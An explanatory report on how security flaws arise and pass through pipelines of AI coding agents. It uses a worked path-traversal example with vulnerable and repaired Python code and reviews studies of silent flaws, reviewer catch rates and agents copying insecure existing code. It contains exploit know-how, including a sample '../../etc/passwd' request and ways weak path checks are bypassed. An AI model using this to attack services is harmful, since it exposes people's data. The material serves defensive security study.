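# Tracing responsibility for a security flaw through a pipeline of coding agents

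## The pipeline, the flaw and three meanings of "responsible"

Many companies now use AI agents to write part of their software. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and tools. It reads a task, opens and edits files, runs commands, and uses the results to choose its next action. Some developers arrange several agents in a pipeline, where one plans the work, another writes the code, and others review and test it. When software from a pipeline has a security flaw, someone has to find out where the flaw came from, which agent should have stopped it, and which person or company answers for the harm. These questions are partly technical and partly legal, and they may not all lead to the same party.

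### How agents divide the work

An agent differs from a model that only completes text because it can use tools. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set as interfaces for reading and editing code, plus a general one for running command-line programs. The output of each tool goes back into the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. An agent can therefore search a project for code to reuse, build its changes and fix them when the compiler reports an error.

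Agents write a large share of new production code in 2026. On GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, they opened more than 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in September, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). Google said in April that AI generated 75% of its new code, subject to approval by engineers, though EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that the share across the industry has not been measured. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents at work every day, according to Sun and colleagues.

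Most of these agents seem to work alone. Sun and colleagues cite a Stack Overflow article of May 2026 that found agentic AI at work remained mostly single-agent and monitored. In that arrangement, a person fills some of the roles. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent Claude Code, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while the agent made most decisions about how to do it. A pipeline with an agent in every role is therefore still less common, but it is convenient to study because each role leaves a separate output that an investigator can examine.

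| Role | Receives | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | A person's request | Requirements and a list of tasks |
| Designer | The requirements | A technical design: files, data structures, interfaces |
| Coder | The design and the tasks | Code |
| Reviewer | The code, the design and the task | Comments and a verdict, approve or reject |
| Tester | The code | Tests and their results |

Two research systems from 2023 are early examples. One of them, *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), is modelled on a software company. A product manager turns the request into a requirements document, an architect turns that into a design, and a project manager splits the design into tasks. An engineer then writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer writes test cases. The two managers share the planner's work, the architect is the designer, and the engineer is the coder. The agents exchange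 documents through a shared pool of messages. Any agent can read the whole pool, but each subscribes only to messages that concern its role.

The second system, ChatDev (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), divides the work into design, coding and testing. It splits testing into code review, which examines the code without running it, and system testing, which runs it. Two agents handle each subtask. One gives instructions, the other proposes a solution, and they talk until they agree. Only the agreed solution passes to the next phase, so that later agents aren't overloaded with text. If the design agents discussed a risk but left it out of their solution, the coder would never learn of it.

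Hand-offs like these let early decisions affect much later work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) reports that in its runs of MetaGPT, each role worked from the previous role's output rather than the shared task environment, so files piled up where the architect's design had put them rather than where the task expected them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) prints a prompt for a MetaGPT reviewer in which the context consists of the design, the task and the existing results, with no separate entry for the user's original request. A requirement that the planner dropped can therefore be missing from everything the reviewer checks the code against.

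### Vulnerabilities that pass the tests

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do harm, for instance by revealing private data or running an attacker's commands. MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue that gives a number to each type of mistake that can lead to a vulnerability. Individual flaws in particular products have numbers in a separate list, CVE.

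The relevant type of flaw is path traversal. According to MITRE's *CWE-22*, it arises when a program uses outside input to build a file path that should stay inside a restricted folder, but does not neutralise special elements, such as "..", that lead out of it. The mistake is old but still common, and ranks sixth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The list also counts ten cases of it in the catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

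Ordinary tests often miss such a flaw. A functional test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one, so one test is enough to check that the service returns march.txt when a user asks for it. But the requirement that the service never return a file from outside the folder covers every input anyone could send, including those that only an attacker would think of. A hundred successful requests for harmless files don't test that requirement.

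Sun and colleagues keep the two properties apart with two scores. For a piece of code *y*, pass(*y*) is 1 if the code does what the task describes and 0 if it does not. For each type of vulnerability *v* that the task could plausibly give rise to, sec<sub>*v*</sub>(*y*) is 0 if the code exhibits that vulnerability and 1 otherwise. The code counts as correct and secure only if the product

pass(*y*) × sec<sub>*v*</sub>(*y*)

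equals 1 for every *v* on the list. A silent flaw is the case in which pass(*y*) = 1 and at least one sec<sub>*v*</sub>(*y*) = 0: the code runs, passes its functional tests and is vulnerable.

The second score is harder to establish than the first. For web services, Sun and colleagues estimate it by running prepared attacks, such as path traversal requests, and checking for effects such as a file read from outside the intended folder. A successful attack proves that the vulnerability exists, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a different attack might have worked.

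A silent flaw also leaves an investigator without a starting point. After a crash or a failed test, an investigator can work backwards from the moment it happened. With a silent flaw, every agent reports success, and the inquiry may begin months later with a complaint from outside. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* that current methods for finding the faulty step in an agent's run assume a visible failure.

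### The running example: a service that returns files

The running example is adapted from one that Bai and colleagues describe. A company keeps monthly reports in the folder `/srv/reports`. An employee asks a pipeline of four agents, with no separate designer, to build a web service that returns a report when a user gives its name.

The planner produces two tasks: read the file, and format the response. It omits a third, which is to keep the path inside the reports folder. The coder carries out both tasks in Python:

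```python
BASE = "/srv/reports"

@app.get("/file")
def get_file():
    name = request.args["name"]
    path = os.path.join(BASE, name)
    with open(path) as f:
        return {"name": name, "content": f.read()}
```

The reviewer compares the code with the plan, finds both tasks done and approves. The tester asks for `march.txt` and `april.txt`, receives the right text both times and reports that all tests pass. The company releases the service. Some time later a stranger sends this request:

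```
GET /file?name=../../etc/passwd
```

The code joins the stranger's text to the base folder, which gives `/srv/reports/../../etc/passwd`. In a path, ".." means the parent folder. The first one leads from `/srv/reports` up to `/srv`, the second up to the root of the disk, and the rest down to `/etc/passwd`, a system file that lists the accounts on the machine. On a modern system that file no longer holds the passwords, but the same method reaches any text file the service is allowed to read, which may well include a configuration file with the key to the customer database.

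A user can also get out of the folder without using any dots. If the user's text is itself a full path, such as `/etc/passwd`, Python's `os.path.join` discards the base folder. This behaviour is documented, as eryksun (2019) explained on Python's bug tracker.

The repair takes a few lines. MITRE advises developers to reduce the path to its plain form before they check it:

```python
base = os.path.realpath(BASE)
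path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(base, name))
if os.path.commonpath([base, path]) != base:
    abort(404)
```

Here `realpath` resolves every ".." and symbolic link, and the comparison then rejects any path outside the base folder. The path has to be resolved before it is compared. MITRE gives an example of a program that only checks whether the raw path begins with `/safe_dir/`, so `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes even though it leads outside that folder. In another MITRE example, a filter removes only the first "../" from the input, so an attacker can get past it by supplying more than one. A reviewer who looks only for the presence of a check, and not at whether it works, would approve both programs.

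One more test would also have exposed the silent flaw as an ordinary bug before release. If the tester had sent the stranger's request and expected a refusal, the test would have failed.

### Three questions about one flaw

Four agents and at least one person had a part in this release. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that when many officials contribute in different ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Political theorists, following Thompson, call this the problem of many hands. The usual remedies place responsibility on the hierarchy or on the group as a whole. Thompson thought these remedies distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed to judge each person by causal and volitional criteria, roughly what that person brought about and how willingly they did so.

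With a pipeline, some of the confusion comes from the word "responsible" itself, which can refer to cause, to duty or to liability.

**Cause.** "Responsible" can describe the steps that caused the flaw, where a step is one action by one agent. The coder put the vulnerable line into the file, and a different line would have left no flaw. But the planner had already omitted the third task, and with that task on its list the coder would probably have written a check. (We can't say more than "probably" without trying it, because a model's output varies from run to run.) The reviewer and the tester added nothing to the code, but either could have kept it from release by rejecting it. All four steps are causes in the loose sense that a different action might have prevented the harm. Naming a single step requires a rule, and the possible rules, such as choosing the earliest contributing step or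 the last chance to stop the flaw, lead to different agents.

In the sense of **duty**, the responsible role is the one that failed to do its job, which depends on what the job was. If the reviewer's instructions asked only whether the code was complete, the reviewer did as instructed, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions. One can also judge the agents by ordinary professional practice. A competent human programmer guards against path traversal even if the plan doesn't mention it, and a competent tester tries hostile input. All four agents fell short of that standard, though perhaps they all followed their written instructions. The people who set up the pipeline should decide which standard applies, preferably before anything goes wrong.

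**Liability** concerns which person or company must answer for the harm. An agent cannot be sued, because it is not a legal person, and it owns nothing with which to pay. Those who might be liable are the company that runs the file service, the employee who accepted the result, the firm that sold or assembled the pipeline, and the provider of the underlying model. The law has its own tests for choosing among them. Facts about cause and duty may serve as evidence under those tests, but they do not replace them. Whether the planner or the coder forgot the check will usually matter little to a customer whose data leaked, but it may matter to the company that runs the service if it hopes to recover its losses from a supplier.

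Small changes to the example can alter some of the three answers and leave others the same. If the employee's request had stated that users may read only files in the reports folder, and the planner had dropped that sentence, the code would be identical, but the planner would also have failed by the standard of its written instructions. If the plan had contained the third task and the coder had ignored it, the planner would no longer be among the causes, and the reviewer would have failed even at checking completeness. If the company had bought the pipeline from a vendor instead of building it, and every agent's output were unchanged, the flaw would have arisen in the same way, but the vendor could also be liable.

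A person can also take over one of the roles. If the employee had written the two-item plan, as people often do when they work with a single agent, the omission would be the employee's, who, unlike the planner, could be asked to explain it. One model may also fill all four roles under different instructions. "The planner" then refers to a set of instructions and a place in the sequence, and the model that wrote the plan also wrote the code and approved it.

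## How a flaw passes from plan to release

In the file service, the planner left out a requirement and the three agents after it let the omission through. Bai and colleagues looked for this pattern in 1,030 recorded runs of agents that wrote or repaired security-sensitive code. They confirmed 170 silent flaws and traced each one to the role whose output first showed it. Multi-agent systems produced 115 of the flaws, and 87 of those began before the coder wrote any code.

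### The runs and the four levels of verification

The tasks, all in Python, came from two public datasets. Each SecurityEval task gives the agent a short piece of insecure code to rewrite securely. Each CVEfixes task gives it a file with a real vulnerability from an open-source project and an instruction naming the CVE entry and CWE type to repair. Bai and colleagues drew 85 tasks from SecurityEval and 65 from CVEfixes, in three rounds of 50. In the later rounds, they chose tasks partly to fill gaps in what they had seen. Their percentages therefore describe this collection of flaws, not how common each kind is in practice.

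Seven agent frameworks (software packages for running agents) attempted the tasks. MetaGPT and ChatDev divide the work among fixed roles. In AutoGen, the agents converse and can take on roles during the run. In AgentCoder, one agent designs tests while another writes the code. Mini SWE-Agent, Aider and OpenHands each use a single agent. All seven frameworks ran on GPT-4o-mini and received no security instructions beyond those in the task. Twenty of the 1,050 planned runs produced no valid output.

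Each result then went through four levels of verification:

- Level 0: the code must parse.
- Level 1: the code must pass the available functional checks. Its imports have to resolve, its structure has to be right, and any tests that come with the task have to pass.
- Level 2: Bandit, a program that scans Python code for insecure patterns, must report no high-severity finding.
- Level 3: a risk score must stay below 15.

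The risk score, which can range from 0 to 100, is

*R* = Σ *w<sub>s</sub>* + Σ *b<sub>j</sub>* · *c* · *t<sub>j</sub>* + 10δ − min(2*n*, 10).

The first sum covers the types of outside input in the code. Data from a web request has weight 4, typed input 3, and files or environment settings 2. The second sum covers dangerous operations, such as running a system command, which has weight 10. These weights range from 6 to 12. The factor *c* is 1.5 if outside input occurs in the same patch, and *t<sub>j</sub>* is 1.3 if the operation matches the task's CWE type. Each factor is otherwise 1. The term δ is 1 if the original vulnerable pattern is still present and 0 otherwise, and *n* counts the kinds of safe practice in the code, up to five.

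Suppose a task is about the weakness of passing text from a web request to a system command, and the patch still does this but validates the input in some way. The input adds 4, the command adds 10 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 19.5, the surviving pattern adds 10, and the validation subtracts 2. The total is 31.5, about twice the threshold. The score comes from pattern matching alone, whereas Sun and colleagues tested their web services by attacking them.

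Code became a candidate if it passed levels 0 and 1 but failed level 2 or 3. The first author read all 252 candidates and dismissed 82 as false alarms, for example where another safeguard already made the risky operation harmless. Of the 170 that remained, 131 clearly contained the vulnerability, and the other 39 contained a relevant attempt at a defence but still left a plausible way in. A second author independently recoded 35 cases, and the two reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

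### Omission, introduction and inadequacy

Bai and colleagues sorted the flaws into three types by what the agent did about security. In omission (82 cases, 48.2%), the agent left out a necessary measure. In introduction (52 cases, 30.6%), it added a vulnerability that the original code did not have. In inadequacy (36 cases, 21.2%), it attempted a defence that did not hold.

In one case of omission, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input and ran it. The agent's patch limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the call that ran the command. The patch passed because the available tests used only harmless inputs. About half of the omissions (42) also left a dangerous call in place. In another 22, the agent omitted a control that nothing in the existing code indicated, so it would have had to infer the need for it from the task. The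 missing path check in the file service resembles these 22 cases.

Path traversal flaws were more often classified as inadequacy. One agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing paths as plain text. In the file service, such a check might test whether the resolved path begins with `/srv/reports`. It would block the request for `/etc/passwd` but accept `/srv/reports-private/salaries.txt`, which begins with the same characters and is in a different folder.

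Agents in ten runs introduced a flaw by writing a secret, such as a signing key or a password, directly into the code. The login logic around it was often correct, so a functional review would find nothing wrong, but anyone who can read the source can read the secret. In another run, the agent generated a test file that reintroduced a vulnerability the agent had already fixed.

The inadequate defences had the highest mean risk score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for introductions. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the kind of code involved, since 33 of the 36 inadequate defences were in code that handles input. A defence against path traversal, for example, has to cover many forms of input, and an agent that recognises the problem may still cover only some of them. The researchers add that a visible but weak control can lead a later reviewer to treat the issue as closed.

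The high mean score for inadequate defences does not show that a weak defence is worse than none. In the formula, a recognised defence can only lower the score, so the high mean reflects how exposed the surrounding code is. The lead is also small enough to depend on a single score. At least one inadequate defence scored the maximum of 100, and without it the mean of the other 35 would be about 15.3, below the 16.7 for dangerous calls that agents left in place. The researchers also rated a smaller share of inadequate defences as critical (5 of 36) than of omissions (17 of 82).

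### Six routes through a team of agents

To find where a flaw began, the researchers read each role's output in order and picked the first role whose output showed the flaw. They then grouped the 115 multi-agent cases by the route the flaw took.

| Route | Omission | Inadequacy | Introduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning-stage omission | 22 | 9 | 0 | 31 |
| Design-originated omission | 22 | 6 | 1 | 29 |
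| Design-originated introduction | 0 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| Direct implementation without review | 10 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Implementation-originated | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| QA-involved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All multi-agent flaws | 54 | 20 | 41 | 115 |

The flaw in the file service began as an omission at the planning stage. The plan was incomplete, the code followed it, and the reviewer approved the code. In nine of the 31 cases of planning-stage omission, the finished code did contain a defence, so either the plan proposed a weak one or a later agent added it.

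In a design-originated omission, the gap first appears in the technical design. If a designer had worked on the file service, the design might have defined a function that takes a file name and returns the file's contents, with no rule about permitted paths. A coder could follow that design exactly and still produce the vulnerable code, and a reviewer who compared the code with the design would find no mismatch.

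The third route also starts with the designer, but the team adds something the task did not ask for. ChatDev and MetaGPT produce configuration templates and other supporting files along with the requested code, and these two frameworks account for all 27 cases. A design for the file service might, for instance, include a settings file that leaves debugging switched on, and the release would then contain a vulnerability even if the main program had none.

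The remaining routes start later. In 20 cases, the coder's work was released without review. In six, the coder introduced the flaw while writing the code, and the last two involved a quality-assurance role.

The first three routes account for 87 of the 115 cases (31 + 29 + 27), or 76%. This share depends heavily on counting the earliest role as the origin. A rule that picked the last agent able to stop the flaw would assign many of the same cases to the reviewer. Because the tasks came with insecure code, "began" for the omissions means the point at which the team first failed to deal with an existing vulnerability.

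The supporting files also explain why introductions made up a larger share of the multi-agent flaws (35.7%, 41 of 115) than of the single-agent ones (20.0%, 11 of 55). Without the 27 design-originated introductions, the multi-agent share would be 16% (14 of 88), slightly below the single-agent share. The difference therefore seems to come from two frameworks that generate a lot of extra material, and it may not apply to teams that write only what the task requires. Functional tests seldom exercise these extra files, and usually no role is assigned to review them for security.

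### Why the reviewer seldom stepped in

The three most common routes all included a reviewer that did not stop the flaw. Bai and colleagues suggest that hand-offs preserve the software's intended function more reliably than its security requirements. Later agents, like the reviewer of the file service, checked progress on the task and did not reopen earlier decisions. No agent's prompt included a general instruction to look for vulnerabilities, so many of these reviewers may have followed their instructions.

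Dividing the work can also separate facts that someone needs to compare. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes a team of four agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, that wrote code for a graphics processor. The researcher agent had the rule for how the chip needs data arranged in memory. The agent that wrote the code had used a different arrangement, which corrupted the results without raising an error. All four agents could read the code, but none opened it to check the arrangement, and they spent many rounds looking for the bug elsewhere. A single agent reached a correct version much sooner. The team at least had a sign that something was wrong, but a reviewer has no such sign when a flaw causes no visible symptoms.

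None of this gives a catch rate for reviewers, because Bai and colleagues counted only flaws still present at the end of a run. If a reviewer caught 900 of 1,000 flaws, the sample would contain only the other 100, all of which the reviewer missed. The word "rarely" in their account of the reviewers therefore applies only to the flaws that got through.

The choice of tasks and model also limits the findings. All the tasks were in Python, and each CVEfixes task involved a single file, whereas many real vulnerabilities depend on several. GPT-4o-mini is a small model and old by 2026 standards. The same flaw often appeared in several frameworks, which may be because of the model they shared or the tasks.

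### Newer models and measured catch rates

A month later, in *Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?*, the same researchers (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) replaced the old model with six newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran six frameworks on 150 tasks from the same two datasets, this time drawn at random within groups of CWE types. They confirmed 95 silent flaws in 3,684 valid runs, or 2.6%, compared with 16.5% in the first study. Better models probably account for much of the fall, but the frameworks and the sampling also changed, and the researchers excluded almost a third of the runs because they produced no valid change to the code.

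The functional checks in the new study were sometimes minimal. SecurityEval supplies no test suites, so level 1 for its tasks required only that the imports resolve and that the original file's functions and classes remain. Most of the confirmed flaws (87 of 95) came from CVEfixes, where some tasks have tests.

In 73 of the 95 cases, the vulnerable code was already in the input file and the agents failed to remove it. The agent introduced the vulnerable code in 19 cases. In 14 of these, the record showed that the agent had ignored the security requirement or chosen an inadequate defence before writing the code. The other five came from runs in which Aider produced everything in one message, so there was no earlier step to find. This fits the earlier finding that problems often start before the code is written, but the support is weaker than it looks because the new method also selects the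 earliest qualifying step and can never place the origin after the vulnerable code.

One of the six frameworks, AG2, runs a group chat that includes a dedicated security reviewer. AG2 accounted for 32 of the confirmed flaws. In 28 of them, the record of at least one reviewer turn showed little or no task-specific checking or attention to the affected code. In one case from the study, a reviewer endorsed a repair to a sorting function and reported no remaining issues, although an unsafe setting was still in place. The count includes only flaws that got through, so it leaves out any flaws AG2's reviewer caught.

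Measuring an actual catch rate requires a set of known flaws that includes those the reviewer finds. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 265 real changes from nine large projects in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser. Nearly all the changes had introduced a vulnerability that someone later reported and fixed; a few were repairs that had failed to remove one. The reviewing agent received the change, its description and the whole repository, but no hint about the flaw. A finding counted only if it explained the root cause, as judged by Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models under test.

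The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the 265 vulnerabilities. The best four each found about three in four, and 23 were missed by all eight. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. If a pipeline passed such a report to the coder, the coder might repair the wrong problem, and everyone could then believe that the flaw had been fixed.

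These rates may be too low or too high for a reviewer inside a pipeline. The vulnerabilities had already got into the code of major projects, so they may be harder to spot than the average mistake. But the agents were explicitly told to review for security and had no flawed plan to compare the code with, which may have made their task easier than judging whether code fulfils a two-item plan.

A reviewer can also catch more flaws by rejecting more code. Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, planted 65 defects in a library of analysis tools. Automatic checks, including tests run twice, let 47 through. A reviewing model from a different provider than the coder's then stopped 46 of those, but the same review also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes. The defects were in scientific code and were not vulnerabilities.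 The reviewer judged whether the code followed a brief from another agent, so it could still have failed to notice a requirement missing from the brief.

### Team structure and the growth of errors

The way agents are arranged may affect whether one agent's mistake grows or disappears. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* reports an early experiment in which researchers made some agents faulty, either by rewriting their instructions or by inserting errors into their messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in teams with a supervising agent, 10.5% in teams of equals, and 23.7% in pipelines, where each agent passed its work to the next. The paper attributes the supervisor's advantage to its seeing several versions of an answer, whereas an agent in a pipeline sees one. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the figures are averages over several types of task.

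Newer models show smaller differences, at least on code. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same tools and total computing budget. It tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on SWE-bench Verified, one of its six benchmarks, where the task is to resolve real GitHub issues.

The researchers measured the growth of errors in two ways. The task-level measure divides a team's failure rate by that of a single agent:

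*A* = (1 − *P*<sub>team</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>single</sub>),

where *P* is the share of tasks solved. A value above 1 means that the team fails more often than one agent does. The other measure works on the traces, and estimates how much extra work failures of coordination cause. In the table below, the third column applies the formula to the shares in the second, and the fourth gives the trace-level estimates, which cover all six benchmarks.

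| Structure | Share of SWE-bench tasks solved | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 51.1% | 1.02 | 5.1 |
| Coordinator only | 50.6% | 1.03 | 4.4 |
| Debate among equals | 49.4% | 1.06 | 7.8 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 44.4% | 1.16 | 17.2 |

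The trace-level figures measure wasted effort more than wrong results. Independent agents scored 17 times the baseline on that measure, yet failed only 16% more often on code. The measure had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. The differences in the second column are also uncertain, because each model attempted only 20 tasks per structure. Read cautiously, the results suggest that no team did better than a single agent on this benchmark, and that teams with some form of cross-checking did better than teams without it. None of the four teams had a planner, coder and reviewer working in sequence.

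*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies a pipeline in which a planner, an executor and a critic answer the same multiple-choice question in turn. Because each agent commits to an answer, readers can see exactly which agent introduced or corrected an error. Barrak counts a repair when an agent corrects the previous agent's wrong answer, and a harm when it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

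A weaker agent late in the pipeline can spoil a stronger agent's work. On a set of programming questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro alone answered 99.2% correctly and GPT-4o alone 69.3%. A simple pipeline with Gemini as planner and executor and GPT-4o as critic scored only 71.7%, because the critic's answer is the one that counts. When Barrak gave the agents a structured hand-off in a consistent format, the same combination reached 98.4%. The hand-off helped much less on a set of logic questions, where it raised the pipeline's score from 78.5% to 82.3%. The questions in both sets were short and had known answers, unlike a request for a web service.

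*Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) traces some code-generation failures to the coder misreading the plan or failing to carry it out. A repair method that adds an explicit interpretation of the plan resolved 83.9% of these failures. It sometimes corrected mistakes in the plan too, apparently because spelling the plan out exposed them. This would help with a requirement that the plan states unclearly, but there is less reason to expect it to recover one that the planner never wrote down.

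Errors also carry over from one stage of a project to the next. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents add features to the same program in successive stages. Agents succeeded at the next stage 70.2% of the time after a stage that passed its tests, and 22.6% of the time after one that failed. Some of that gap may arise because difficult projects are difficult at every stage, but the traces show that inherited defects were common in the later failures. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to errors in its input and use this to model how errors travel through the whole team. They used the model to decide where agents should look up information, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval. They tested six kinds of workflow on knowledge and reasoning tasks, but not on code.

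All of these experiments score results by visible success or failure. The second study by Bai and colleagues comes closest to comparing structures for hidden vulnerabilities. It counted silent flaws in 49 of 1,753 valid multi-agent runs (2.8%) and 46 of 1,931 single-agent runs (2.4%), which are nearly the same rate. The multi-agent frameworks differed far more among themselves. AG2 had silent flaws in 32 of 563 runs, Deep Agents, in which a planner delegates to other agents, in 13 of 522, and CAMEL, a dialogue between a planner and a coder, in only 4 of 668. CAMEL's figure is low partly because 292 of its runs failed the syntactic or functional checks, mostly by leaving out functions from the original file, and code that visibly fails cannot count as a silent flaw.

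## Causes outside the team: existing code and a shared model

Every route so far begins with an agent in the team, but a flaw can also start earlier. Suppose the company's repository already contains a service that returns invoices, and it appends the user's text to a folder path without checking the result. The coder opens this service to see how the company writes such services and copies the pattern. The planner still left out the third task and the coder still wrote the vulnerable line, but the earliest cause is now a file that no agent in this run wrote.

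The model can be another outside cause. If all four agents run on the same model, and that model tends to overlook hostile file names, this tendency may explain both the planner's omission and the reviewer's approval.

### Identical tasks beside secure and insecure code

Sun and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested the effect of existing code by giving agents identical tasks and varying only the security of the surrounding code. The first set of 96 tasks covers 24 web services, each in four programming frameworks. The agent writes a new service in a repository that holds either no other service or up to five finished ones. These neighbours can have some of the same types of vulnerability as the new service, but the new service doesn't use the neighbours and the instructions don't mention them. The researchers prepared two working versions of each neighbour, one secure and one insecure.

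The second set has 20 pairs of tasks in five real C and C++ projects, including the video library FFmpeg. The researchers removed the code at the site of a known memory-safety vulnerability, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not access. The agent writes the missing code from a short description. Similar code elsewhere in the project has the relevant safeguard in one task of the pair and lacks it in the other.

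Claude Opus 5, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted both sets. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra attempted only the C/C++ tasks. The measure builds on the two scores from the first section, pass(*y*) and sec<sub>*v*</sub>(*y*), and averages their product over all tasks *t* and all implementations *y* that the agent writes in a context *C*:

pass<sup>sec</sup>(*C*) = E<sub>*t*</sub> E<sub>*y*</sub> [ ∏<sub>*v*</sub> pass(*y*) × sec<sub>*v*</sub>(*y*) ]

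The pass<sup>sec</sup> score is the share of runs that end in correct and secure code. In the C/C++ tasks, "correct" means only that the project builds, and "secure" means that one input known to trigger the vulnerability does not crash the program.

Insecure neighbours lowered this share by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. (The paper writes these differences with a per cent sign, but they are percentage points.) The fall ranged from 2.1 points for Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. With 288 runs per model and condition, 2.1 points is about six runs, so the consistent fall across all three models is more convincing than the individual figures.

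The C/C++ effect was much larger. The share of secure implementations was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure, with an average difference of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. These tasks can't be done without the surrounding code, so there was no neutral condition, and the gap combines the harm from insecure examples with the help from secure ones. The gap is also not typical of C/C++ work, because the researchers chose sites of known vulnerabilities that had similar code elsewhere in the project, and only 253 of the 804 candidates had such code.

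Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs show how this happens. The task was to complete a function in the smart-card library OpenSC that adds two bytes to a file path. A neighbouring file contained nearly the same function for another type of card, and in both runs the agent copied the block it needed from there. In the secure version of the project, that block first checked that the path had room for two more bytes, and the agent copied the check too. In the insecure version, the check was missing and the agent did not add one, so the test input crashed the program.

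The type of vulnerability mattered too. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new service had small and inconsistent effects. When the researchers gave the neighbours only one type of flaw, that flaw became more common in the new service, with the largest increases for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser). An old invoice service with a path traversal flaw is therefore a plausible source of the one in the file service, while an old service with weak password storage would be an unlikely source.

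### What instructions changed

Telling agents to follow a project's existing style, as many developers do, made the problem worse. For GLM 5.3, it doubled the drop caused by insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points. It also widened the gap between secure and insecure C/C++ projects for all five models, to 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the web services, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code returned Opus 5 to the level it reached with no neighbours, helped GLM 5.3 somewhat compared with the default prompt, and left GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged. Secure neighbours also helped less with this warning than with the instruction to follow their style. The agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without becoming better at telling good examples from bad ones.

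A general reminder to follow security best practices substantially raised the share of secure code, but models still wrote secure code less often when the surrounding code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the reminder, wrote secure code in every C/C++ run with secure surroundings and in 68% of runs with insecure ones. Across the five models, the difference between secure and insecure surroundings was 11 to 32 points with either the warning or the reminder. So a company that had put a security reminder in the coder's instructions could not rule out the old invoice service as a cause.

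### The agents' own explanations

After GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written vulnerable C/C++ code, Sun and colleagues also asked them to review it for bugs and, in a separate copy of the conversation, to explain why they had written it that way. The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of reviews. In 76.5% of explanations, they said they had followed another part of the code that had a similar flaw. They had rarely warned about the flaw unprompted, doing so in between 0% and 11.8% of their final messages on vulnerable code, depending on the model.

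The 76.5% is weak evidence of how often existing code caused the vulnerability. The model explains its code after writing it, in a conversation that still contains the neighbouring file, and "I followed the existing pattern" is a plausible answer whether or not the file made a difference. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so there is no rate for secure code to compare with the 76.5%. An agent that had copied the OpenSC check would probably have cited the same neighbouring function.

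The controlled comparison is much stronger evidence, because only the surrounding code changed. Out of 100 C/C++ runs in each context, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9 times with secure surroundings and 58 times with insecure ones. As a rough estimate, at most 9 of those 58 failures would have happened anyway, so at least 49, or about 84%, depended on the insecure context. The estimate doesn't identify which failures those were, and an investigator with one vulnerable release has only one run to look at. A record that the coder opened the invoice service just before writing a nearly identical line is then better evidence than any account the coder gives later.

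### Code left by earlier agents

A pipeline of coding agents may also have written the old invoice service. Sun and colleagues suggest that each vulnerable contribution can become a template for the next, though they tested only a single step.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) followed ordinary functional mistakes over longer sequences. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started from whatever code the previous one had left. The researchers recorded mistakes with hidden tests and did not show the agent the results. Agents failed about twice as often on requests that started from broken code as on those that started from clean code.

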